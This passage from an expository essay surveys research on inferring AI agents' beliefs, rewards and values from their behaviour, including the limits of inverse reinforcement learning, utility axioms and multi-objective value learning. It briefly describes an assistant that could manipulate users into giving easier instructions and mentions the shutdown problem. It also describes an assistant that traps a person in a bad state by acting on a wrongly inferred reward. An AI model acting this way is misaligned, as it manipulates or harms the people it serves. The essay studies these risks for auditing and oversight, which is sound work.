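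*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) isolates the problem of beliefs by assuming that the observer knows the AI system's utility, and knows that it chooses whatever it expects to give the highest utility, but doesn't know its world model. The term "world model" is used for many kinds of model, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Here it means a causal model that specifies what would happen under each decision and each outside change. The 2025 paper also assumes that the system is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

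In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The patient's blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can tell them apart. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which patients do well under two possible world models.

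| Patient type | Usual level | Usual outcome, A / B | Level fixed at 1, first model, A / B | Level fixed at 1, second model, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models predict the same outcomes in the original environment, so no amount of data from it can favour one over the other. They agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is at level 1 anyway, but disagree about the other three types, which nobody has seen at level 1. Once the second drug holds blood pressure at level 1, an AI with the first model expects A to succeed 20% of the time and B 80%, so it chooses B. An AI with the second model expects 80% for A and 40% for B, so it chooses A. Both AIs want patients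 to do well, so knowing this reward function exactly would not be enough to predict which treatment an AI would choose.

Bellot and colleagues study an observer predicting an AI's decisions in a new environment where someone has fixed a variable such as blood pressure. They prove that the observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative looks better even under the assumptions least favourable to that alternative, among those the data leave open. When the AI sees no further information about the patient, the observer tests A by supposing that every patient whose usual level is 0 would do badly with B and well with A. B then scores 0.4, from types 1 and 4, while A scores 0.8, from type 4 and the three unknown types. B is 0.4 behind, so the observer can't rule out A. In the same test for B, A is 0.8 behind, so the observer can't rule out B either.

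B's measured advantage among patients already at the new level therefore has to be larger than the share of patients who are not at that level. In this example 60% are not, so no results could have ruled out either treatment. Suppose instead that 90% of patients are usually at level 1, and that those who do well at that level make up 80% of all patients with B and 30% with A. B then scores at least 0.8 and A at most 0.4, so the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A. Predictions are therefore possible when the new environment resembles what the AI has mostly seen.

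Predictions become impossible when the observer knows that something will change but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour then can't rule out any decision. Some knowledge of the change may help. If the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have level 1, and the observer knows only that figure, the AI could rate B at most 0.55 below A. But it could still rate A below B by as much as 1, the maximum, so the observer can't make a firm prediction.

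The bounds can also allow for imperfect agents. If the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the true probabilities, the largest possible disadvantage of B grows from 0.4 to 0.55 and that of A from 0.8 to 0.88. If the AI notices only large differences in utility, the better decision must have a correspondingly large advantage. The AI might also have learned to pursue a proxy for the patient's health. If the proxy indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well, the two figures become 0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the data give no information about what the AI will choose.

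An auditor might also want to know whether the AI believes it is treating people fairly. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if belonging to a different group would not have changed the outcome. They prove that on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the AI's beliefs about the size of this change could always lie anywhere in an interval of width 1 that includes zero. Behaviour therefore can't show that the AI believes it is being unfair or that it believes it is close to fair.

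### Testing AI systems in designed environments

Experimenters can get around some of these limits by rerunning an AI system in environments they choose. In the medical example, they could simulate patients with their blood pressure fixed at level 1 and see which treatment the AI picks. Because the utility is known, this choice shows which treatment the AI believes is better in that environment. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI is grounded in several environments, the bounds on its decisions in further environments can only get tighter.

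The essay *Learning human preferences* uses the term "black-box access" for testing a system in designed situations, and says that full access reveals the system's full policy. Even this can't separate the planner from the reward, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes that the observer knows the full policy. Designed tests therefore help much more with predicting behavior than with explaining motives. They also rely on the system acting the same way in a real situation.

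An experimenter can learn more by giving the agent goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) observes that IRL infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and shows how to infer a world model from a policy and a goal. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals that can't both succeed, and the agent's action reveals which one it considers more achievable.

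To find out what an agent believes about the sticky gate, for example, the experimenter could ask it to bring about either of two results: the gate opens on more than k of the next 100 pushes, or it opens on k or fewer. If the agent has to begin with a different move for each, its first move shows which it thinks is more likely. An agent that believes the gate opens 40% of the time will switch its first move when k is around 40.

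Richens and colleagues give a guarantee for agents that can achieve sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of a transition, the recovered probability differs from it by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.4 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and at most 0.10 for one that succeeds half as often. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound for a perfect agent is 1.4 percentage points, so its world model could leave the event out entirely, which matters if the event is an accident.

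The guarantee assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and an agent that is competent at the goals it receives. The agent doesn't have to obey the usual axioms of rationality, but it must be able to plan ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

In principle, an experimenter could assign a system goals, infer its beliefs from how it pursues them, and then use those beliefs to interpret what it does without an assigned goal. With language models, experimenters can also measure beliefs alongside choices. But inferring beliefs this way relies on the system pursuing the goals it is given, and an auditor may be trying to find out whether it does. Consistent success at many different goals would be some evidence that it does, but wouldn't show how the system behaves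 when no one has given it a goal.

### Assuming competence

Another way to narrow the options is to assume that the agent is good at achieving its goals. Shah and colleagues start with the weaker assumption that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. They note that this doesn't exclude an agent that minimises −R everywhere. They then also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some of the tasks.

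Assuming that the agent is near-optimal excludes the minimiser, so it stops the observer from inferring the exact opposite of the agent's values. It doesn't exclude the other artificial pairs, because an agent with zero reward is optimal whatever it does, and so is the greedy agent that gets a reward of 1 for following its own policy. To exclude these, the observer must also restrict the reward, for instance by requiring it to depend on what happens in the world and not on which action the agent takes. Competence is also an odd assumption when the observer is trying to explain a system's failures, because it will lead them to interpret a persistent mistake as a preference.

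Knowing the reward in some tasks is more informative. If an agent behaves differently in two tasks that differ only in their rewards, its planner must depend on the reward. The observer can also see what mistakes the agent makes in these tasks and correct for them in others. For people, the observer might use common sense to judge what they want in simple tasks. For an AI system, the training reward would be convenient to use instead, but the system may not have learned to pursue it.

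Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. They trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, then adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the agent's behaviour. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one. However, the network planned imprecisely, and the resulting errors far outweighed this benefit, so an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better. This limitation comes from the tools they had in 2019, not from the assumptions.

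An agent's bias can make its rewards easier to infer if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever of two prizes it values more, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the prize it values more, so an observer who knows it is optimistic can infer which one that is.

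### Reading the system's program

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show what an observer could learn from an agent's internal workings. Alice has a full house, and only an unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. She calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but calling is rational under each because her beliefs differ too.

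Reading Alice's program could distinguish the two cases without putting her in a new situation. In one case, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if the estimate is below one half. Reading the program works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. An experimenter could also show Alice Bob's cards and see whether she still calls when she is certain to win, though this test assumes that she acts sensibly on what she sees.

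*Learning human preferences* treats this as a general problem. White-box access means being able to follow every step of a program, and structured white-box access adds knowledge of which parts are beliefs, preferences and action selection. The essay argues that white-box access doesn't provide this knowledge, because swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves a diagram with the same arrows. Choosing the simplest labelling doesn't help either, because it may treat nearly the whole program as action selection and leave almost nothing for beliefs and preferences, which gives the indifferent agent again.

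To do better, the observer has to say what would make something a preference. The essay suggests that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives. Each such requirement excludes some labellings, and a few might leave only sensible ones. But a system's beliefs, preferences and biases could also be so entangled that even many labelled examples would not separate them.

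## Proofs and arguments about what one number can express

The proofs so far assumed that an agent has a reward function and examined whether an observer could find it. But it may be that no reward function can reproduce the agent's preferences, and then more data won't help. A reward function normally takes only the current step as input and returns only one number. Including more of the situation in the input can make up for the first limitation, but it doesn't help if representing the preferences takes more than one number.

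### Four conditions for a utility function

In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the four conditions, or axioms, under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences between gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains them using an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate. Independence requires that an agent who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Continuity requires that, for some weighting of the coin, a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly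 as good as a banana for certain.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when it ranks every gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, under some utility function. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

Each axiom rules out a different kind of agent. Without completeness, an agent has no ranking for some pairs of options, but any single utility function would still imply one. Without transitivity, an agent can prefer the apple to the banana, the banana to the chocolate and the chocolate to the apple. No three numbers can be ordered this way, which is why experimenters have looked for such cycles in language models. Without continuity, an agent can value some things infinitely more than others.

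Without independence, numbers may still rank gambles, but a gamble's number is no longer the average of its outcomes' numbers. The best-known violation of independence is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed $1 million to prefer the 11% chance too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites this paradox as a sign that the axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals.

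### Gaps in a ranking

An agent with no preference between two options may hold them exactly equal, or it may have no ranking of them. Philosophers distinguish the two cases by improving one option slightly. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, considers a career in accounting and one in skydiving. If someone held the two careers exactly equal, a small raise in the accounting job's pay would make them prefer it to skydiving. If they still have no preference after the raise, they didn't hold the careers equal, and their preferences are incomplete.

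Philosophers disagree about what this test reveals. Chang thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test can't distinguish incomparable options from options for which "better than" is vague. The disagreement matters less for predicting choices, because on either account a small raise doesn't settle the choice between the careers. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show in *Small amendment arguments* that a gap in the ranking doesn't have to prevent rational choice. Someone offered all three jobs can sensibly reject the original accounting job and take either of the others.

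With a noisy agent, the test needs an extra comparison. Let A and B be the two options, and let A+ be the improved version of A. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent picks A and B equally often. If the improvement is small, the agent will pick A+ over B only a little more than half the time. Its odds depend only on differences in value, so it must pick A+ over A exactly as often as it picks A+ over B. An agent that almost always picks A+ over A but picks A+ over B only about half the time can't be following a single score with Boltzmann noise.

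A set of utility functions can represent an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set scores the first at least as high and at least one scores it higher. Suppose one function measures security and another excitement. Accounting scores 8 and 2, skydiving 2 and 8, and better-paid accounting 8.1 and 2. The agent prefers the better-paid accounting job to the original, but has no preference between either accounting job and skydiving. Aumann developed utility theory without completeness in 1962. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) relies on a multi-utility theorem, which states that a suitable set exists if the preferences still satisfy independence and a continuity condition.

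Representing an agent with incomplete preferences takes a whole set of reward functions, even if the observer knows everything about the agent. An observer may also keep a set of reward functions because the data don't distinguish between them, but that set describes the observer's ignorance, and more data may shrink it.

Incomplete preferences can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose an assistant earns 10 for carrying out an easy instruction and 2 for a hard one. If it maximises its total reward across all instructions, it gains 8 whenever it persuades the user to ask for something easy instead of something hard. Making the reward depend on context therefore doesn't by itself remove preferences between contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on work by Thornley, suggest an assistant that ranks all outcomes under each instruction but doesn't compare outcomes across instructions.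 It would still try to carry out its instructions well, but it would have no preference about which ones it got. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

### Strict priorities

A delivery robot that never trades safety for speed would pick the route with the lowest chance of an accident and use travel time only to break ties. It would prefer a fast safe trip to a slow safe trip, and a slow safe trip to an accident. Continuity then requires some gamble between a fast safe trip and an accident to be exactly as good as a slow safe trip. No such gamble exists, because any chance of an accident makes the gamble worse than the slow safe trip, and with no chance of an accident the gamble is better.

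An ordered list of utility functions represents this robot exactly. Economists call such a list a lexicographic utility because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies a two-layer list to the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an AI agent that people can switch off but is still useful.

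A single utility function can imitate a list that puts avoiding accidents strictly before saving time if it gives accidents a very large penalty. If an accident counts as much as a million lost minutes, the robot will accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of an accident only if doing so saves at least a minute. An observer who never sees the robot accept extra risk learns only that the penalty is above some level. A strict priority and a large enough penalty both fit this behavior, and they lead to different choices only when the risk per minute saved is smaller than any the robot has turned down.

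A very large penalty on risk may even be a more realistic description than a strict priority. Two real routes almost never carry exactly the same risk, so a robot that considered speed only to break ties would in effect ignore it. A robot that is careful but still reasonably quick must either trade risk against speed at a finite rate or ignore risks below some threshold.

An agent can also seem to have a strict priority when it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that even if some amount of one good is better than any amount of another, a precise number may still measure the difference. For example, suppose an agent values saving n minutes at n/(n + 1) and avoiding an accident at 2. No amount of time saved can make up for a certain accident. But a 10% risk of an accident lowers the expected value by only 0.2, and saving one minute adds 0.5,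 so this agent takes the risk. An experimenter has to offer it gambles to distinguish it from the strict robot.

### Three kinds of task that reward functions miss

A utility function can give any number to a complete run of events, whereas a reward function has to build that number up step by step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine what is lost when the reward is a single number that depends only on the current step. They say that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including bad ones. Learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, they argue, so the reward has to compare the imperfect policies that the algorithms do find.

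One proof concerns agents with several objectives. It shows that if an agent's ranking of policies depends only on the expected total for each objective, a single reward can reproduce that ranking only if the reward is a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

Suppose an agent has three plans, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. An agent that judges each plan by its lower score picks the third plan, because the lower scores are 0, 0 and 4. A weighted sum with weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second gives the plans values of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, and no choice of weights selects the third plan.

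A model that assumes a weighted sum of the two objectives with Boltzmann noise gives the third plan at most a one-in-three chance, whatever the weights. It reaches one in three only when the choice is completely random. An observer who used this model and watched the agent pick the third plan every time would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't care about either objective.

A utility function that gives the plans 0, 0 and 4 predicts the choice perfectly, so the problem is the weighted sum rather than the use of a single number. This changes if the agent can toss a coin and cares about the worse of its two expected scores. Tossing a fair coin between the first two plans gives expected scores of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. The agent values the first two plans equally but prefers the coin toss to either of them. This violates independence, and no utility function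 allows it, because the average of two equal utilities is that same utility. If the agent instead cares about the worse score in whichever outcome occurs, the coin toss is worth 0 to it, and the utility function still works.

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers policies that can randomise, so it shows that a single reward can't express many natural rules for combining objectives. These include giving one objective strict priority over another, maximising the lowest score, counting how many objectives reach a target, and maximising one objective once another reaches a threshold. The only exceptions are cases where the rule makes no real difference, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

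These results concern the full ranking of policies, and predicting only an agent's best policy is easier. In any one environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on safety makes the strict robot's best policy optimal under the weighted sum. The sum then goes wrong only in ranking other policies, or in a new environment where the weight is too small.

A Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current step, also can't make some policies optimal without making others optimal too. It determines which actions are optimal in each state separately, so it can't express "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then going left in some states and right in others is optimal too. It also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate report Miura's related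 result that constraints can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in strictly more cases than a Markovian reward can.

Their second class of tasks involves risk. An agent might prefer a guaranteed 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by making each extra unit worth less than the one before. If the value of a pile of coins is the square root of their number, the first coin adds 1 and the second about 0.41. The reward for picking up a coin therefore depends on how many the agent already has, which the current step may not show. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals differ only in zero point and unit. So none of the standard formulas for risk aversion can be turned into a Markovian reward. They grant exceptions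 in particular environments, such as one where only a single path leads to each state, so that the state shows what the agent has collected.

They call their third class modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every state from which the agent can't return. But if a modal task really depends on how the environment works, no single ordinary reward expresses it in all environments.

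If a room's door locks behind anyone who enters, an agent that wants to keep its way back open and an agent that dislikes the room will both stay out. If someone removes the lock, only the second agent still has a reason to stay out. Skalse and Abate think that modal instructions could make agents safer. An agent that avoids states close to danger, and not only danger itself, has some protection if its training simulation underestimated the risk.

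In the coin and door examples, the reward lacks information. If it also depended on the number of coins, or on whether the way back was open, it could express these preferences and still be a single number.

### The reward hypothesis and the use of history

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues tried to settle it by finding exactly what it assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A Markovian reward can express the goal exactly when these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

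According to the fifth axiom, adding the same step before two possible futures must multiply the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the futures. Someone who cares about keeping promises violates this axiom. They might prefer staying at home to visiting a friend, but prefer visiting if they have promised to go. Putting the promise at the start of both futures reverses the preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

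Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a similar conclusion with a slightly different extra axiom. They warn people who use IRL that a reward function may not adequately capture the preferences of an agent that isn't known to satisfy the axioms.

There is a simple way to avoid the fifth axiom. If the first four hold, a utility function u gives a number to every history. Let the reward for a step t after a history h be

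r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The rewards along a run then add up to the utility of the whole run, so maximising their sum is the same as maximising u. Each reward is still a single number, but it depends on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues note that calculating it may require remembering the whole past, which a limited agent may not be able to do.

The state often needs to include only a small part of the past. In the promise example, it only needs to record whether the person has made one. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) does this systematically by combining the environment with a monitor that keeps track of the relevant events. It proves that an agent that sees the monitor's state can act optimally without other memory. However, each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so recording 20 separate promises can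 multiply it by more than a million. An observer also has to know which facts the agent keeps track of.

With the right facts in the state, a scalar reward can express promises, coins and locked doors. It still can't express gaps in preferences or strict priorities, because the method starts from a utility function and agents with such preferences don't have one. Abel and colleagues recommend knowing what the five axioms exclude and being open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't conclude that researchers should give up rewards. Their main example of a restrictive axiom is completeness, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks happiness and justice can't always be compared.

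### Money pumps

Defenders of the axioms argue that an agent that violates them can be led into guaranteed losses. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. If it starts with C, a trader can swap it B for C, then A for B, then C for A. The agent ends up with C again, but has lost three pennies.

A similar argument supports completeness. Someone with the better-paid accounting job has no preference between it and skydiving, so they might swap. They also have no preference between skydiving and the original accounting job, so they might swap again. Each swap seemed acceptable, but together they leave the person with lower pay for the same work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Gustafsson with the most extensive version of these arguments, which defends completeness first and then uses it to defend the other three axioms.

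They also describe Thornley's reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid job, it would refuse the original accounting job. Petersen has formalised a rule for making choices in sequence that protects such agents from all money pumps.

This reply seems sound, but it makes the agent's choices depend on its past. A skydiver who once had the better-paid accounting job refuses the original accounting job, while another skydiver with the same preferences might accept it. An observer who tried to fit a fixed ranking of jobs to both skydivers would find their choices inconsistent.

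Even a successful money-pump argument would show how an agent should choose, not how a particular trained system chooses. Training may remove inconsistencies that reduce a system's reward, but it does not select against those that leave the reward unchanged. Full consistency can also take too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can make choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable computing time.

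### A reward that fits any behaviour

A scalar utility function can still explain the two skydivers if utility depends on the whole history of trades, but a function with that much freedom can explain any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns more utility to apples than to oranges might explain this, but so does one that assigns 1 to this exact sequence and 0 to every other.

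Rewards that depend only on the current step have the same problem. A reward for doing whatever the agent does fits any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that this makes the reward hypothesis true whenever the goal is to follow such a policy. In an environment with 20 states and two actions in each, specifying this reward takes 20 entries, as many as listing the agent's action in each state. The reward adds no information to that list and gives no prediction for a 21st state.

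If the reward must be simple or must predict new choices, there may be no reward that fits. Supporters of scalar rewards can't allow any reward when arguing that one always exists, then allow only restricted rewards when arguing that it explains something.

The same standard applies to richer models. A long enough list of objectives or a large enough set of utility functions can also fit almost anything, and may do so more easily because it has more free parameters. A richer model should replace a scalar one only if it predicts new choices better, or predicts them equally well with less to specify.

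### Values as reasons

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists object to scalar rewards even for agents that satisfy every axiom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. Concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty also describe what makes an option better, which is why people can apply them to new cases. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action furthers that goal.

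One proposal is to model decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each relevant value, then tries to weigh the values against each other, and finally decides. The second stage depends on context and may fail. One example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may judge each option on both counts and still not find either better overall.

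A reward function returns one number, but the calculation behind it can be as complex as necessary. For example, a large neural network could score how helpful an answer is. But the score doesn't include the reason behind it, so an observer who sees only the scores will struggle to predict how they change when that reason no longer applies.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, develops this point. Hardly anyone has ever had to act on their wish not to have a scorpion in their bedroom, yet everyone can predict that a stranger has this wish. They infer it from other things the stranger values, such as health. Values explain one another in this way because many are instrumental, meaning that people value one thing because it helps bring about another. Other values are terminal, meaning that people value the thing for its own sake. A utility function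 can record that someone values both being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that they value the vaccine because of the flu.

In De Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose a woman rates having flu at −100 and the discomfort of a flu vaccination at −2, and believes that the vaccination reduces her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth −2 + 0.15 × 100 = 13 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, its value falls to −2 and she has no reason to have it. An observer who had seen her get vaccinated before, and inferred that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, would still expect her to go.

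Treating means as ends can do more damage when a machine acts on the inferred reward. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has three states, which one can picture as everyday life, queueing for a concert and being at the concert. A step of everyday life is worth 0, a step in the queue −1 and a step at the concert 20. Each step of everyday life has a one-in-fifteen chance of leading to the queue. From the queue, a person can go into the concert and then return to everyday life. Someone who always goes in gains 19 every 17 steps on average, or about 1.1 per step.

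People choose to queue, so an assistant might infer that queueing is mildly pleasant and give it a reward of 2. With that reward, going in to the concerts yields about 1.3 per step and staying in the queue yields 2. The assistant would therefore keep the person in the queue forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices makes this kind of mistake when the choices reflect what people expect to happen later. The harm depends on the environment, and it is severe here because the concert is hard to get back to and the queue is easy to stay in.

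Supporters of scalar rewards can accept all of this and still use a single number. De Font-Reaulx's formula uses one number for how much the agent values each outcome for its own sake, and accounts for the rest of the outcome's value through the agent's beliefs about causes and effects. Marklund and colleagues likewise assume that a true scalar reward describes the person's terminal goals. On this view, a scalar reward is the right description of an agent's ends, and the mistake is inferring it without a separate model of the agent's beliefs. That model is hard to infer, but neither example requires a second number for the ends themselves.

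The democracy example might require one, because its conflict is between ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what people want. But they also say that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other within a particular context, so a local utility function can represent their preferences there. They value reward functions for being compact, since a complete list of comparisons would take a lot of space and give little guidance in new situations. A scalar reward is therefore easier to defend for a system doing one kind of task with settled trade-offs than for a system that moves between roles whose aims nobody has weighed against each other.

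## Simulated agents with several objectives, constraints or task rules

A researcher who programs an agent's values can check whether an algorithm recovers them. Researchers have run this check on algorithms that infer constraints, rules about the order of events, or weights on several objectives. In most of these tests, the simulated agent follows exactly the decision rule that the algorithm assumes, which a trained system might not do. The results therefore show what the algorithms can do under good conditions.

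### Several objectives

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each value, such as efficiency, its own reward function. An agent's value system is a set of weights on these rewards, and the agent seeks the highest weighted sum. In the paper's example, a driver chooses between a city route that scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway that scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the driver takes the highway although it is slower.

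This choice limits the possible weights. The highway loses 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability, so a driver prefers it only if efficiency counts less than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. Choices between other routes would narrow the range further. But the observer needs to know how each route scores on each value to do this calculation. The driver's choices don't reveal those scores, because the choices depend only on the weighted total, and infinitely many pairs of scores give the same total.

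The method therefore starts by having experts compare pairs of runs on one value at a time and rate how much better one run is than the other. The city route's lead of 0.3 on efficiency corresponds to a rating of e^0.3/(e^0.3 + 1) ≈ 0.57, where 0.5 would be a tie. A neural network then learns, for each value, a reward function that reproduces these ratings. If the experts said only which run was better, the observer would know the order of the routes on each value but not the differences that the weights multiply.

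The algorithm keeps these reward functions fixed and uses IRL to find the weights. It starts with initial weights, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often this agent and the observed one take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the process.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter who can take seven actions and face 1,200 situations weighs professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people no matter what). In the other, drivers on 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For each simulated agent, they took 1,000 random pairs of runs and checked whether the recovered values ranked the two runs in each pair in the same order as the true values. The table gives some of the results.

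| Simulation | True weights | Recovered weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Driver | 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |
| Driver | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The recovered weights were within 0.002 of the true ones for all six firefighters, but off by more than 0.1 for some drivers. Even so, agents with the recovered weights took the same routes as those drivers, except when routes were tied. In this road network, driving on the faster roads also uses less fuel, so moving weight from efficiency to sustainability often doesn't change the driver's route.

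The error could matter on other roads. The driver in the last row doesn't care about fuel and would burn any amount of it to save a little time on an equally comfortable route. A driver with the recovered weights would refuse that trade once the extra fuel was more than about three times the time saved, on the simulation's scales. Observing the same roads for longer would not show which description is right, so an experimenter would need roads where speed and fuel use conflict more sharply.

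Two weights are much easier to identify than a reward function with a separate number for each of the firefighter's 8,400 combinations of situation and action, but that is because the expert ratings have already determined everything else. The weighted sum is also a scalar reward, so the list of objectives doesn't predict any behaviour that a single reward function couldn't. But the list describes an agent with a few named numbers, which makes it easier to compare agents and see what they trade off.

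The method also has the limits of weighted sums, which can't express strict priorities or an agent that cares only about its worst score. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that one set of weights won't fit a driver who favours efficiency on open roads and sustainability in crowded areas, and suggest learning separate weights for each context. They haven't yet tested the method on real data about sequences of decisions. Even in the simulations, they used each agent's actual policy to calculate how often it took each action, instead of estimating this from a sample of runs.

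The assumption that everyone understands the values in the same way seems the hardest to justify for an AI system. The experts' ratings determine what counts as professionalism. If a system had learned a different idea of professionalism, the algorithm would still return a weight for professionalism, but that weight would apply to the experts' idea, not the system's.

### Bans and penalties

Suppose a delivery robot never crosses a lawn, and each detour it has taken to avoid one has reduced its reward by 4 or less. A robot that maximises its reward and has a penalty of 5 for crossing would behave this way, and so would a robot with an absolute ban on crossing. If the next detour would reduce the reward by 7, the robot with the penalty will cross, because 5 is less than 7, while the robot with the ban will still go around.

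If the robot crosses, its penalty is between 4 and 7. If it goes around, it might have a ban or a penalty above 7. As with strict priorities, longer detours can't prove a ban.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simple reward with a set of hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than a reward alone. Their algorithm assumes the reward is known and infers the constraints. It uses the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a run is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A 2026 successor, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, builds on the same model.

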